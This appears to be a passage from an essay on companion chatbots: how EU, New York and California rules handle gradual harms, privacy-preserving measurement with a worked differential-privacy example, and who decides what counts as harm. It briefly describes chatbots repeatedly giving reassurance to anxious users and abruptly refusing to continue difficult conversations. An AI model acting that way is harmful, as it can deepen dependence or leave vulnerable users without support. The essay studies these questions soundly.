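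The code of practice for the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and companies sign it voluntarily. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The description of manipulation mentions influence over several turns of conversation, which tests of single replies would miss. But it refers to strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which may not include a lonely person's growing dependence on a friendly assistant. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include gradual harms, but the code doesn't require a test for them.

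Two early American laws on companion chatbots rely mostly on rules that an inspector can check in a single session. New York requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. For users the operator knows to be minors, it adds a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

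A three-hour timer does respond to the length of a session, but someone who opens the app twenty times a day for ten minutes may never see the reminder. A count of referrals measures how often the safeguard operated, not whether the referred users got better. Neither law requires an operator to find out whether people become more dependent or isolated over time.

### Privacy, and who decides what counts as harm

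Every test design that follows real people requires a record of what they have said, often about their health. Li and colleagues warn against using trajectory safety as an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and call for getting consent, collecting as little data as possible and keeping it only briefly.

For some questions, a developer doesn't need to know anything about an identifiable person. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, which adds random errors to the data before it leaves the user's device. Suppose each phone checks whether its owner asked for the same reassurance more than 20 times this week. It reports the true answer with a probability of three quarters and the opposite answer otherwise. If a share p of users really did so, the share of phones that report "yes" is

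0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

If 27 per cent report "yes", the true share is about 4 per cent. With 100,000 phones, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. The developer can compare two versions of its assistant this way without learning much about a user from any single report. But nobody can use the data to help a particular user who is in trouble.

To measure harm, someone also has to decide which changes are bad. Doctors agreed only modestly about the SIM-VAIL replies, which suggests that expertise won't settle every case. One of the study's referees pointed out that good therapy for psychosis often involves treating unusual experiences as normal, which someone using a checklist could mistake for playing down symptoms. The same referee noted that most people who don't know how OCD works would also offer reassurance, and asked whether an AI should do better. Weilnhammer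 and colleagues answered that it should, because chatbots are always available, reach millions of people and often seem authoritative. Availability is the most convincing of these reasons, because a chatbot can generally keep offering reassurance after a friend would have lost patience.

A company that acts on its own view of what is good for users risks treating adults like children. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them like a coach. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and users could overrule it. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult may set aside, for example by asking for role-play.

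Choice has limits here because the people an assistant affects most may be the least likely to turn on a mode that challenges them, and months of use may have shaped what they want. Developers could reasonably track a short list of outcomes that almost everyone regards as bad, such as crises, lost sleep and use that people say they can't control. They could judge other changes by goals that users set at the start.

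The objection about paternalism is stronger against interfering with users than against measuring what happens to them. A company can find out that its new version makes people lonelier, and fix it, without overruling anyone. Intervening in a conversation needs more care because it can itself do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue to a therapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. In psychotherapy, endings that patients did not choose are associated with worse outcomes. Nobody has shown that the same is true of chatbots, but a developer could test this by randomly varying how its assistant ends such conversations and asking people afterwards how they are.
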